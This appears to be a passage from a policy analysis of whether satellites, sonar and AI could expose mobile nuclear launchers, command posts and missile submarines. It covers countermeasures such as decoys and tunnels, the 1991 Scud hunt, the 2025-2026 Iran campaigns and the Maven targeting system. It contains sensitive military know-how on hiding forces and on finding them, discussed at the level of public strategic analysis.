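Lieber and Press, who wrote the Belfer Center brief on hardening and concealment, also made the best-known case that mobile forces are becoming easier to find. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argue that new sensors are steadily undermining states' ability to hide their weapons. Modern sensors collect many more kinds of signal than Cold War sensors did, watch for longer and send back data in real time.

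Lieber and Press's main evidence on launchers is a study of how much of North Korea's road network could be covered by remote sensors. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, calls the analysis impressive but warns that it could give readers an exaggerated impression. Lieber and Press acknowledge in a footnote that the results do not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. China has about 80 times North Korea's area and Russia about 140 times. A radar satellite can concentrate on a country as small as North Korea, but it has to leave most of the ground unexamined when it passes over Siberia.

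Lieber and Press presented their case to physicists in *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*. In a 2018 letter to the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society*, MacDonald and the physicist Rachel Carr objected that the paper listed improvements in sensors without comparing them with improvements in hiding. Lieber and Press replied that hiding had become much harder, because crews now had to time their movements around growing numbers of radar satellites and also deal with threats such as unattended ground sensors. But they agreed that countermeasures could work, and expected rich countries to protect their forces more easily than poor ones. The two sides therefore disagree less about North Korea than about Russia and China.

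Cost estimates for a radar system have varied widely. In 1998 the US government began Discoverer II, a programme that aimed for 24 satellites at about $100 million each. Officials expected a large system to cost less than $10 billion over 20 years. Congress ended the programme in 2000 because it doubted the costs and schedule.

In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for Congress, examined several designs for finding and tracking mobile launchers. Fetter and Sankaran summarise the results. The most capable design had 21 satellites, which would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to develop and build and another $33 billion to $49 billion to operate for 20 years. It could image a given area at one-metre resolution for only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. When set to detect moving targets, it could watch fairly fast vehicles for 40 to 67 per cent of the time under the most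 optimistic assumptions. Raising imaging coverage to 75 per cent would take 88 satellites at one-metre resolution or 300 at 0.1 metres, and each extra satellite would cost about $1 billion.

Li reached a similar conclusion through a different analysis. Li assumed that a system of 21 satellites would work as planned, but found that terrain, turns and simple camouflage would still prevent it from tracking a launcher continuously. Li expected the United States to need several times as many satellites and much more powerful radars.

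*Hide and Seek*, the 2021 MIT thesis by MacDonald, has the most thorough model. It simulates groups of satellites, the launchers they would detect, the attacker's growing uncertainty about each launcher's position, and the warheads needed to cover that uncertainty. It then applies these simulations to attacks on a large and a smaller nuclear power. Tracking took 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. This agrees fairly well with the older official estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, whose design comes to $3.1 billion to $4.5 billion per satellite over 20 years, or roughly $160 billion to $230 billion for 50.

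Radar satellites have become much cheaper since 2007. By 2021 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched radar satellites that weighed 85 kilograms and cost $5 million to $10 million each. Launch prices have fallen too. At the $1,500 per kilogram that Fetter and Sankaran give for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, launching one of these satellites would cost about $130,000.

The saving is smaller than the difference between these prices, because it takes many small satellites to match one large one. A radar's capacity to search for moving targets over a wide area depends on its power multiplied by the area of its antenna, and by that measure an ICEYE satellite has about one hundredth of the capacity of the 2007 design. Matching one large satellite would therefore take about 100 ICEYE satellites, which would cost $500 million to $1 billion, compared with about $1 billion in 2007 dollars for the large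 one. Matching 50 large satellites would take about 5,000 small ones, at $25 billion to $50 billion before launch, operation and replacement.

Launching thousands of small radar satellites would be expensive but is no longer out of the question, since SpaceX alone had more than 5,800 working communication satellites in April 2024. Thousands of small satellites would leave shorter gaps in coverage than 50 large ones, see each road from more angles and be harder to disable. Cost is therefore a weaker objection to tracking than it was in 2007, though developers would still have to show that small radars can follow slow vehicles reliably.

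The United States is now building satellites that track moving targets for its conventional forces. In August 2025 a Space Force general said the service planned to launch its first satellites for tracking ground vehicles within a year, as Albon (2025) reported in *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission*. The service has since created its first operational unit for moving-target satellites, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*. In July 2026 the nominee to lead the Space Force called such systems a top priority for deterrence, as Wolfe (2026) reported in *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities*.

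Part of this effort is for tracking aircraft, which is a different task from tracking launchers. Aviation Week's *Pentagon Awards More Space-Based Airborne Target Tracking Contracts* reports $615 million for three such contracts. Its *Space Force Expects Demonstrable AMTI Capability In Two Years* reports that the Space Force expects its first regional coverage within two years and a full constellation by 2028. This timetable also appears to be for aircraft, so it does not show that the United States will be able to track launchers across Russia or China by then.

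China is building up its military satellites too. Fetter and Sankaran wrote in 2024 that it had launched more than 400 satellites in two years, as part of an effort to use them for surveillance and targeting. They do not say how many carry moving-target radar. The United States has no mobile launchers for such satellites to find, so they would mainly affect mobile nuclear missiles in Russia and Asia.

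Satellites that can follow tanks can also look for missile launchers. Lieber and Press argued in their 2018 reply that the United States will keep improving its sensors for conventional war, and that the same sensors will put other countries' nuclear forces at greater risk. An attacker may therefore acquire much of a system for tracking launchers without deciding to fund one.

### Command posts that have to communicate

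Mobile command posts are also road vehicles, but there are far fewer of them than launchers, so searching for them by appearance is even less efficient. In the imaginary country with a million truck-sized vehicles, the detector's correct reports of ten command posts would be mixed in with about 1,000 false alarms.

The small number of command posts also helps the attacker. Using a dozen warheads against each of ten command posts would take 120, which Russia or the United States could easily spare. Attacking command posts might also seem more useful than attacking the same number of launchers, because it could delay or confuse orders to the entire force. Back-up systems might still get an order through, however.

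A command post's greatest weakness may be its radio, because it has to collect reports and send orders. A launcher crew can spend days listening for orders without transmitting, and a receiver gives satellites very little to detect. Fetter and Sankaran note that satellites might be able to locate and track a command post if its transmissions are distinctive. Even without reading the messages, software could learn that a certain pattern of short signals tends to come from a headquarters, or that several units always reply soon after a particular transmitter sends a signal.

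With such a clue, radar or optical satellites could search a small area with few other vehicles, but this would help only if the satellites passed over before the command post moved.

Command posts can reduce this risk by compressing messages into very short bursts, changing frequency rapidly, or communicating by laser or buried cable. Cables are the safest of these against interception from space, but a command post can use them only where it can plug in, and an attacker may discover those places in peacetime. A command post could also stay silent until an attack had begun, which would protect it until then but leave leaders less sure that it was ready to take over.

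False radio traffic is a more ambitious defence. Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to produce many decoy signals that are hard to tell from real ones. They think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. With 200 decoys for each of ten command posts, an attacker would have 2,000 false locations to check.

The attacker's best response is to compare the radio signals with other evidence. A transmitter alone in a field does not look like a headquarters with vehicles, guards and generators. If images ruled out 99 per cent of the 2,000 decoys, only 20 would remain alongside the ten real command posts, few enough for an attacker to strike all 30. Cheap transmitters may therefore protect a command post only if the defender places them beside convincing vehicles or where satellites cannot observe them.

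### Countermeasures and the replies to them

FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the systems for hiding vehicles and the systems for finding them as evolving in response to each other. A countermeasure therefore has to work against an attacker's future sensors as well as its current ones.

Netting is the oldest and cheapest method of concealment. Modern nets can hide a vehicle's heat as well as its shape, and Li cites reports that Chinese crews already used nets that distort infrared signals. Other materials absorb radar. But a net works best on a parked vehicle, and an attacker's software may detect a change in a patch of woodland from one day to the next. The defender can respond by putting up nets in many places and leaving most empty.

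Crews can also make a moving launcher harder for radar to see, by covering it with absorbent material or a shell that reflects the pulses away from the satellite. A weaker echo means that each satellite can detect the launcher only at shorter range, so the attacker needs more satellites for the same coverage. Li calculated how many:

| Strength of the launcher's radar echo | Satellites needed |
|---|---|
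| Normal | 21 |
| One fifth of normal | 50 |
| One fiftieth of normal | 200 |
| One thousandth of normal | About 2,100 |

The last row is a theoretical limit, and Li acknowledges that the front of a launcher would be hard to shield. Even reducing the echo to one fiftieth may be difficult for a muddy vehicle with wheels, mirrors and a cab. Forcing an attacker to buy 200 satellites was probably a decisive defence when each cost $1 billion. Mass-produced satellites weaken this defence, but their small radars have less power for detecting faint echoes.

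Tunnels block every sensor in orbit. The American radio station KETR (2018) reported that commercial satellite images had revealed a North Korean base with tunnels for missile trucks. The images showed where the base was but not which tunnels were occupied. An attacker who knows where the entrances are can watch them or try to block them in the first strike. Tunnels are therefore most useful when a country has many more of them than launchers, or when crews can leave unseen before a war begins.

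Decoys make an attacker waste time and warheads. If a country had 100 launchers and 500 decoys that the attacker could not tell apart, the attacker would need 7,200 warheads to aim a dozen at each, several times as many as any country has deployed. But even if a decoy looks real in a single image, software that tracked it over several months might identify it because it never goes in for repairs, never travels with guards or weighs too little to leave deep tracks in mud. To make decoys behave like real launchers, the defender would need extra crews and escorts, which would cost much more than an inflatable dummy.

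A defender can also disguise real launchers as ordinary lorries, which Fetter and Sankaran consider particularly effective. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile and launcher that would fit inside a vehicle that looked identical to a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Even with the sharpest satellite images, analysts could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads. *North Korea's New ICBMs*, in The National Interest, cites reports claiming that Pakistan has moved nuclear weapons in unarmoured civilian vehicles in normal traffic.

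A better network would not help here, so the attacker would have to look for unusual behaviour, such as a lorry that leaves a guarded base, avoids towns and never delivers anything. AI might be good at this if it could follow thousands of lorries for weeks, but that would again require nearly continuous coverage. Disguise also makes an accident or theft more likely, because a disguised launcher cannot travel with an obvious armed escort.

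Moving a missile without its warhead removes some of this danger. Li recommended that China occasionally move a few mobile missiles in peacetime, choosing cloudy weather and good routes, and hide them at new sites while the warheads stayed in safe storage. Because the crew could wait weeks for the right conditions, an attacker would have to watch every day to avoid missing the move. But someone must later take the warheads to the missiles, and an attacker who followed those vehicles might find both.

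The defender can also keep its best decoys, covers and false signals out of peacetime exercises, so that an attacker's software has no examples of them to learn from. But crews who seldom practise with them may use them badly under pressure.

Cheap satellites and better software will probably make carelessness much more dangerous for launcher crews. In a small country with few roads and little money, launchers might rarely be safe outside their tunnels. Russia and China have more space, more vehicles and the means to combine several countermeasures, so continuous tracking of all their launchers still looks unlikely. Their command posts may be more exposed, because there are few of them and they must eventually transmit.

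## What happened when armies hunted mobile launchers in war?

No country has ever attacked another's mobile nuclear missiles. The closest evidence comes from wars in which air forces hunted launchers for conventional missiles, especially in Iraq in 1991 and in Iran in 2025 and 2026. The Cold War also provides evidence about tracking, because the United States spent years trying to follow Soviet mobile nuclear launchers.

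### The search for Iraqi Scuds

Scuds are Soviet-designed ballistic missiles with a range of several hundred kilometres. During the Gulf War of January and February 1991, Iraq fired 40 of them at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia, according to GulfLINK (1996), a US Defense Department archive of declassified records. One hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 Americans.

Before the war, allied intelligence had identified 64 fixed launch positions in western Iraq. Aircraft destroyed or neutralised them in the first days, but Iraq never tried to use them, according to the blogger secretaryrofdefenserock in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*. Iraq fired its missiles from mobile launchers instead.

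The effort to find those launchers was large. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 2,493 sorties, or flights by single aircraft, against Scud targets. Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) quotes a lower figure of about 1,500 from the nuclear policy analyst James Acton. Acton counted only sorties against launchers, while the larger total may include raids on fixed sites and stores.

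American commanders announced during the war that aircraft had destroyed 16 mobile launchers and 30 fixed ones. Iraq said the allies had hit none. Time later reported that UN inspectors had supervised the destruction of some launchers, that Iraq claimed to have scrapped the rest itself, and that no evidence disproved this. A Pentagon spokesman conceded that the damage "was less than we previously thought".

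The official post-war study, the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), could not confirm the destruction of any mobile launcher. Aircrews and special forces had reported destroying about 100, five times as many as the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, had said Iraq had. The survey concluded that most, and possibly all, of these were decoys, tanker trucks or other objects that looked like launchers to the allies' sensors. It is unclear how many were purpose-built decoys.

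According to The National Interest's *What the Great Scud Hunt Tells About a War With North Korea*, infrared scanners in 1991 could not distinguish launchers from ordinary trucks and sometimes mistook herds of goats for them. A modern neural network would probably make fewer such mistakes. But even when aircrews saw a Scud take off at night and so knew roughly where its launcher was, they managed to target the launcher less than 20 per cent of the time. Better recognition software would not have solved that problem unless a sensor could also have kept the launcher in view as it drove away.

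Commandos also searched on the ground, and reported finding nine launchers under a bridge on the road from Baghdad to Amman and preparations elsewhere for a final salvo of up to 29 missiles. The doubts raised in the survey apply to these reports too. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a 2001 study by the research organisation RAND, found that the terrain and Iraqi countermeasures made the teams' task extremely difficult.

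The hunt may still have reduced the number of attacks. Iraq fired about five missiles a day in the first ten days and about one a day in the remaining 33. GulfLINK attributes the drop to the intensity of the search, and crews who feared aircraft would plausibly have hidden more and fired less. Iraq may also have been saving missiles, so it is uncertain how much of the drop the hunt caused. Firing fell this far without one confirmed loss of a mobile launcher, so the rate of fire is a bad guide to how many launchers are left.

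American officers were pessimistic about hunting mobile launchers. Kipphut, writing for the Air War College, concluded that locating and destroying them takes a great deal of time and resources. In *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment*, Stanley (2006) called the effort "haphazard and unsuccessful" and argued that a single nuclear, chemical or biological warhead on one of those Scuds would have changed how people remember the war.

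### Did the United States do better against Soviet launchers?

The political scientists Long and Green think analysts have learned the wrong lesson from 1991. They argue that the United States tracked Soviet mobile missiles and submarines better than most experts believe.

Their evidence begins in 1985, when the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile. That July, President Reagan's administration ordered an urgent programme to make such missiles vulnerable to attack. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. The government set up a well-funded Mobile Missile Task Force to find the necessary intelligence.

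Much of the work relied on radio. An SS-25 launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a support vehicle and at least one security vehicle, all of which might transmit. Satellites could locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, but the content of a message could reveal the launcher's exact position. For example, a crew might report being at "Location XYZ", a name analysts had already matched to a particular clearing. Matching names to places would take years of listening and of comparing messages with satellite images. The SS-25 and its launcher together weighed more than 100 tonnes, so only some roads could carry them, which narrowed the search further.

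The United States also began developing a stealthy high-altitude drone, the Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System, to watch launchers from inside Soviet airspace. A 1988 Air Force analysis found that new procedures could cut the time needed to retarget ten land-based missiles to just under 12 minutes.

It is much less clear how well any of this worked. The NSA history spends two pages on mobile missiles, but censors blacked them out. A Russian officer wrote that American satellites had located the SS-24, a missile carried by train, by intercepting coded signals between the trains and their command centres, but the officer's source was the Western press, so this is not independent Russian confirmation. The intelligence historian Matthew Aid also reports successful interception of signals from the SS-24 and from the SS-20, a shorter-range road-mobile missile. Intercepting a launcher's signals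 does not reveal where every launcher is. The government cancelled the drone after the Cold War, before it entered service.

Long and Green acknowledge many of these gaps and take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked, but they show that the government took the task seriously and had some success. Even if the programme had reached its goal, a quarter to a half of the Soviet launchers would have survived.

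Their argument that the Scud hunt was an unusually hard test is stronger. The United States had not mapped Iraq's hiding places and prepared launch sites before the war. Iraqi crews received orders by landline or courier, so there was little radio traffic to intercept. Scuds also weigh less than half as much as an SS-25 and are easier to move and hide. American pilots took few risks to find them because Scuds could not threaten the United States itself. The pilots also dropped conventional bombs, which must land far closer to a launcher than a nuclear warhead to destroy it.

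A nuclear-armed state could use landlines and couriers, as Iraq did, but its launchers would be less free to move, and an attack on the cables or the leadership could leave crews without orders. Leaders could avoid this by giving crews permission in advance to fire, but few would want to give a junior officer in the field that authority.

Long and Green also list improvements since 1991. The RQ-170, a stealthy American drone, flew undetected over Iran and Pakistan, although one crashed in Iran in 2011. The Real Time Regional Gateway, first used in Iraq, combines intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites to locate a telephone within moments. Agents or aircraft can plant sensors disguised as rocks beside roads, and tracking devices are small enough to hide on vehicles. Such tools could fill some of the gaps between satellite passes, but most require someone or something to get close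 to the launchers first.

Preparation can make these hunts more successful. On the first day of Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, Israel's air force destroyed most of the group's longest-range rockets. Most of the smaller rockets survived.

### The campaigns against Iran

Israel had much more time to prepare for its war with Iran in June 2025. By the ceasefire on 24 June, after 12 days, Israel said it had destroyed or disabled about 200 launchers, roughly half of Iran's total. Iran still fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar on 23 June. By the start of the next war, Israel estimated that Iran had about 470 launchers. Iran must have built, bought or dug out many launchers in eight months, unless Israel's earlier figures were wrong.

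The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. On 9 March President Trump said Iran's missiles were "down to a scatter". That month Israel said it had put about 60 per cent of Iran's launchers out of action. This total combined about 200 launchers that strikes had destroyed with about 80 stuck in underground sites whose tunnel entrances Israel had bombed.

Much of the later disagreement comes from how each side counted the launchers in blocked tunnels.

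| Date in 2026 | Source of estimate | Launchers remaining | Does this include trapped launchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Israel | About 40% | No |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half | Possibly |
| Early April | Israel | 20–25% | No |
| Mid-April, after the ceasefire | US officials | More than 60% | Includes about 100 that Iran had dug out |
| Early May | US intelligence | About 70% | Unclear |

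The early April figures come from Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Their sources said so many launchers survived mainly because Iran had spent decades preparing tunnels and caves, and because its crews were firing and then moving before aircraft could find them. A Pentagon spokesman called the report "completely wrong".

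Within ten days of the ceasefire that began on 8 April, Iran had recovered about 100 launchers from underground, according to Mazzetti, Entous and Barnes (2026), in *For Iran, Flexing Control Over Waterway Is New Deterrent*. The May assessment also found that Iran had regained access to roughly 90 per cent of its underground missile sites, according to the Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). Because they were short of bombs that could reach deep targets, American commanders had often chosen to block the entrances. The White House denied that Iran had rebuilt its forces.

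If Iran began with 470 launchers, 70 per cent of them would be about 330, so the war had permanently removed about 140. That is fewer than the 200 that Israel said in March it had destroyed. Israel may have overcounted, Iran may have added new launchers, or the two governments may have started from different totals. These rough estimates suggest that a large share of the launchers the campaign had put out of action were trapped, not destroyed.

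Iran's rate of fire made the hunt look much more successful. On 19 March defence secretary Pete Hegseth said that ballistic missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90 per cent. If about half the launchers were intact in early April and firing was still down by about 90 per cent, the average surviving launcher was firing a fifth as often as before. Some were behind rubble, and other crews may have been hiding or saving missiles. Israel, the Gulf states and American troops still faced regular barrages.

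Fighting resumed in July. *US military completes 12th straight night of strikes on Iran* (Singh, 2026) reports that American forces were hitting missile and drone stores, among other targets. In November US officials estimated that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. Even the lower figure was more than half the pre-war stock. The estimate still had a range of 1,000 missiles after months of war and intense surveillance, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports that the officials had low confidence in it.

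### What did AI contribute?

The best-documented AI system in the 2026 campaign is Maven, which the US military began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The software company Palantir built the current version, which combines information from many sources and helps staff choose targets and plan strikes. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Over the first five weeks, American forces struck about 12,300 targets, an average of about 370 a day.

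This shows that a military using AI can process a very long list of targets quickly, but not how the targets got onto the list. Many were probably buildings, air defences and bases that analysts had identified long before the war, and planning a strike on those is a different task from finding a lorry in the mountains. There are no public figures for how many of the 1,000 were mobile launchers, how many launchers software detected before a person did, or how often it mistook another vehicle for one. Even less is public about the use of AI in the 2025 search.

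Maven could have helped indirectly. In 1991 aircrews seldom attacked a launcher even after seeing it fire, so software that passed a sighting to the nearest aircraft a few minutes sooner might have made a real difference. The campaign against Iran appears to have destroyed far more launchers than the one against Iraq. But the attackers in 2026 also had better drones, satellites and guided bombs, and nobody outside the governments involved can separate the effect of AI from the effect of that equipment.

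A strike that hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children showed what can happen when information is out of date. Newsweek cites reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Whatever part software played, faster processing cannot correct an old record unless someone or something checks it against new information. There was time to check in this case because a school does not move, but the record of a mobile launcher's position can be wrong within minutes.

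### How much would be different in Russia or China?

The United States and Israel had what the White House called "overwhelming air dominance" over Iran, so their drones and aircraft could wait overhead, follow a vehicle and attack it within minutes. To do this over Russia or China, an attacker would first have to fight through their air defences, and the fighting would give launchers ample warning to disperse. Long and Green suggest that stealthy drones could slip through gaps in China's defences, particularly in the west. A few drones might get through, but watching an entire force would take many, and losing one could reveal the operation.

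The size of China and Russia would make the search even harder. China has nearly six times Iran's area, and Russia has about ten times. Much of both countries is unsuitable for heavy launchers, so the difference in the area to search would be smaller, but there would still be many more roads to watch.

Time may matter most. The hunt in Iraq lasted about six weeks and the first phase in Iran more than five. In both, launchers gave away their positions by firing, and an attacker who missed one could try again the next day. In a disarming strike, the attacker has to find the launchers before any of them fires. A blocked tunnel would also have to stay blocked, because a nuclear-armed state whose crews and command system survived might still retaliate weeks later. Iran reopened enough tunnels to free about 100 launchers in ten days, although it did so during a ceasefire, and radioactive fallout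 would make such digging slower and much more dangerous.

A conventional campaign can succeed while missing many launchers. By Israel's most favourable count, 20 to 25 per cent of Iran's launchers were still in action. The same result against Russia's 198 mobile intercontinental missile launchers would leave 40 to 50 able to fire, not counting submarines.

Some differences would favour a nuclear attacker. Nuclear warheads can destroy a launcher without hitting it directly, intercontinental launchers are larger than most of Iran's, and a government that feared nuclear retaliation would take risks that American pilots avoided in 1991. The United States does not assume that mobility will protect its own conventional launchers in the Pacific. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats their survival against China's forces as an open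 question.

North Korea resembles Iran much more closely than Russia or China does. It relies on tunnels and has weaker air defences, and it is less than a tenth of Iran's size. An attacker might destroy or trap a large share of its launchers in the first hours. But Iran's launchers came back out of tunnels that its enemies had bombed for weeks, and North Korea would need only a few of its own to do the same.

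## Could AI make missile submarines easier to find?

The radars and cameras on satellites can pick out a lorry, but not a submarine 100 metres under the sea. Salt makes seawater conduct electricity, so a radar pulse entering it drives small electric currents, which turn the pulse's energy into heat. At the frequencies that imaging radars use, almost none of the pulse gets deeper than a few centimetres. Light goes further, but water absorbs it and particles scatter it, so little sunlight gets below 200 metres even in the clear open ocean.

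Sound travels much better. It bends towards water where it moves more slowly, and the deep ocean has a layer where its speed is lowest. Sound in this layer can travel for hundreds of kilometres without touching the surface or the seabed. In the middle latitudes, the centre of the layer is roughly 600 to 1,200 metres down, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). The US Navy's SOSUS network, a set of underwater microphones dating from the Cold War, uses this layer to listen for submarines.

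### How passive sonar works

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. It works even against quiet submarines, but a submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echo. A hunter that needs to stay hidden uses passive sonar, which only listens for the sound a submarine makes.

Navies listen for submarines with hydrophones, which are underwater microphones. They fix long rows of hydrophones, called arrays, to the seabed or tow them behind ships and submarines. Sound from a submarine usually reaches one end of the array slightly before the other. Software shifts the recordings in time so that sound from one chosen direction lines up and adds together, while most noise from elsewhere does not. It repeats this for every other direction, and in each one it checks for extra loudness over a broad range of frequencies and for the steady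 tones of machinery turning at a constant rate.

This gives a bearing but not a distance. To locate the submarine, the hunter has to move and take more bearings, or combine bearings from several arrays.

Submarine designers have responded by reducing noise. They mount pumps and turbines on flexible supports so that less vibration reaches the hull, and they design quieter propellers. *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the machinery in one recent Chinese attack submarine probably rests on airbags. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) finds that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking despite better sonar. Nuclear submarines have become so hard to detect that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

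Background noise from ships, waves and animals also hides submarines. Stefanick cites measurements showing that noise in one deep part of the South China Sea changed by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In one Arctic sea, growing ship traffic has been raising noise by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in power. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) adds that warmer oceans will change how sound travels, and so how well submarines can hide.

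Chinese naval researchers estimated how far away two kinds of US array could detect Chinese submarines in a strait about 250 kilometres wide.

| Array | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Towed by a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Fixed to the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

Two seabed arrays could cover the strait if each detected submarines up to 63 kilometres away, but it would take 25 if the range were 5 kilometres.

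### What would an extra three decibels be worth?

Suppose AI lets a sonar detect a submarine at half the signal-to-noise ratio it needed before, without more false alarms. How much this 3-decibel gain extends the sonar's range depends on how the sound spreads.

In deep, open water, sound spreads out as a sphere and its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a sonar that needs half the intensity can detect a submarine about 1.4 times as far away. In shallow water or in the deep sound layer, sound cannot spread far up or down, so it spreads out as a cylinder. Its intensity is then inversely proportional to the distance, and halving the intensity needed doubles the range. A gain of G decibels multiplies the range by 10^(G/20) under spherical spreading and by 10^(G/10) under cylindrical spreading. Water and the seabed also absorb some sound, so the real improvement would be somewhat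 smaller.

Fetter and Sankaran estimate that US missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. A sonar with a range of 10 kilometres covers about one millionth of that area.

| Sonar | Range | Area covered | Sonars needed for 300 million km², without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 10 km | 314 km² | About 955,000 |
| 3 decibels better, spherical spreading | 14 km | 628 km² | About 477,000 |
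| 3 decibels better, cylindrical spreading | 20 km | 1,257 km² | About 239,000 |

Even in the best case, hundreds of thousands of sonars would still be needed. Builders could also cancel the whole gain by halving the sound the submarine makes. A tenfold rise in background noise would more than cancel it, cutting a sonar's original range to about a third under spherical spreading and to a tenth under cylindrical spreading.

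A gain of 10 decibels would be far more serious for submarines, because it would multiply the area each sonar covers by 10 to 100 and cut the number of sonars needed to between about 10,000 and 95,000. Doubling the number of hydrophones in an array gains about 3 decibels at best, so getting 10 decibels from software alone would be like having ten times as many hydrophones. Nobody outside the navies knows how much AI has improved their sonars.

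### What can AI add to sonar?

AI can search long recordings for faint, intermittent tones and separate the sounds of whales and trawlers from those an operator should examine. Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) reports that Australia, Britain and the United States were turning to AI to analyse sensor data in the hunt for Chinese submarines. But the sea changes constantly, and classifiers that learn from examples can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

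The most recent academic assessment of these technologies is *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez 2026), published in International Security. It tests AI, quantum sensors, sensors in space and advanced acoustics against the demanding standard of whether each could expose missile submarines to a disarming strike. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and calls that advance "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Sanchez considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will materialise in the coming decades.

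Sanchez's summary makes clear that this conclusion is about submarines that can already survive, so it is less reassuring for a state whose submarines are noisy enough for an enemy to follow now. Several decades is also a long time to forecast when AI is improving so quickly. But much of the difficulty is in the signal, because even better software can recover little once background noise has swamped a submarine's sound.

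Stefanick's review of published work supports this. Neural networks improved some sonar tasks, especially when researchers combined them with models of ocean physics, but they still did worse as the signal weakened. The US Defense Department cleared the review for release in February 2024, so newer networks may well perform better than the ones it covers. Because the review needed clearance, it also could not have disclosed a secret breakthrough.

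### How long would a search take?

Stefanick worked through an example that is roughly right for either Russia or China. Five missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres of sea near home. The United States sends ten attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines. Each moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres, with no false alarms. The Americans know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in, so they assign two hunters to each fifth, and nobody interferes with them.

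Each hunter sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide, so a pair covers 9,600 square kilometres a day and needs 63 days to search its 600,000 square kilometres. If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would have found all five by then. But a moving submarine can enter water that the hunters have already searched. If it moves at random, the chance that they find it within t days is about 1 − e^(−t/63), or roughly 95 per cent after 180 days. The chance that they find all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180.

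With 3 decibels of extra gain, the 180 days would fall to about 130 under spherical spreading or 90 under cylindrical spreading. Either would still be too slow for an attacker who begins searching in a crisis. The assumptions also strongly favor the hunters. American submarines have at least ten times as much ocean to hide in, so the same number of hunters would take at least ten times as long to find them.

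A faster method, which avoids the search, is to wait outside a port and follow each submarine as it leaves. But the hunter has to stay close for weeks without being detected. It must also keep manoeuvring to estimate its distance from the target, which usually requires moving faster than the target while staying quiet.

### Why the same sensors help the defender more near home

An attack submarine near an enemy's coast is itself a target, so Stefanick treats the hunt as two competing searches. Suppose that, on average, the defender's sensors would detect the intruder once every 20 days and the intruder would find a missile submarine once every 60 days. The defender would then have a 75 per cent chance of succeeding first (1/20 divided by the sum of 1/20 and 1/60). Adding enough sensors to double the defender's detection rate would raise that to 86 per cent.

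Adding sensors is much easier close to shore, where cables can supply power and carry data and repair ships don't have far to travel. The defender doesn't need to hide, so it can use active sonar, with a few loud transmitters and many silent receivers that an intruder cannot detect. AI may also work better there, because fixed sensors record the same stretch of water for years and the defender knows which of its own vessels were passing. The defender therefore has well-labelled training data, while an attacker gets only brief recordings from distant seas.

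Even after an intruder finds a missile submarine, the submarine can lead it past hidden sensors that could detect it, and the defender can distract it with recordings of submarine noise. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone that imitates a submarine and can travel more than 1,400 kilometres, though there is no independent evidence of how well it works.

Protecting submarines in this way ties up ships and aircraft that a navy needs elsewhere and keeps the submarines in a relatively small area. An enemy could also cut the cables or destroy the sensors in a conventional war. Stefanick expects protection to improve faster than the threat but does not compare the costs of the two in detail. The geographical part of the argument is stronger, because any given sensor is easier to install, power and repair near its owner's coast than near an enemy's.

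### Could another kind of sensor replace sonar?

A moving submarine disturbs the water, and some of the disturbance can reach the surface. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a shallow, fast submarine makes waves 0.1 to 0.2 metres high. An imaging radar might detect these in its sharpest mode, but only if its operators already knew where to point it. A submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 kilometres an hour) at a depth of 100 metres would make no detectable surface waves, so AI could not find it this way.

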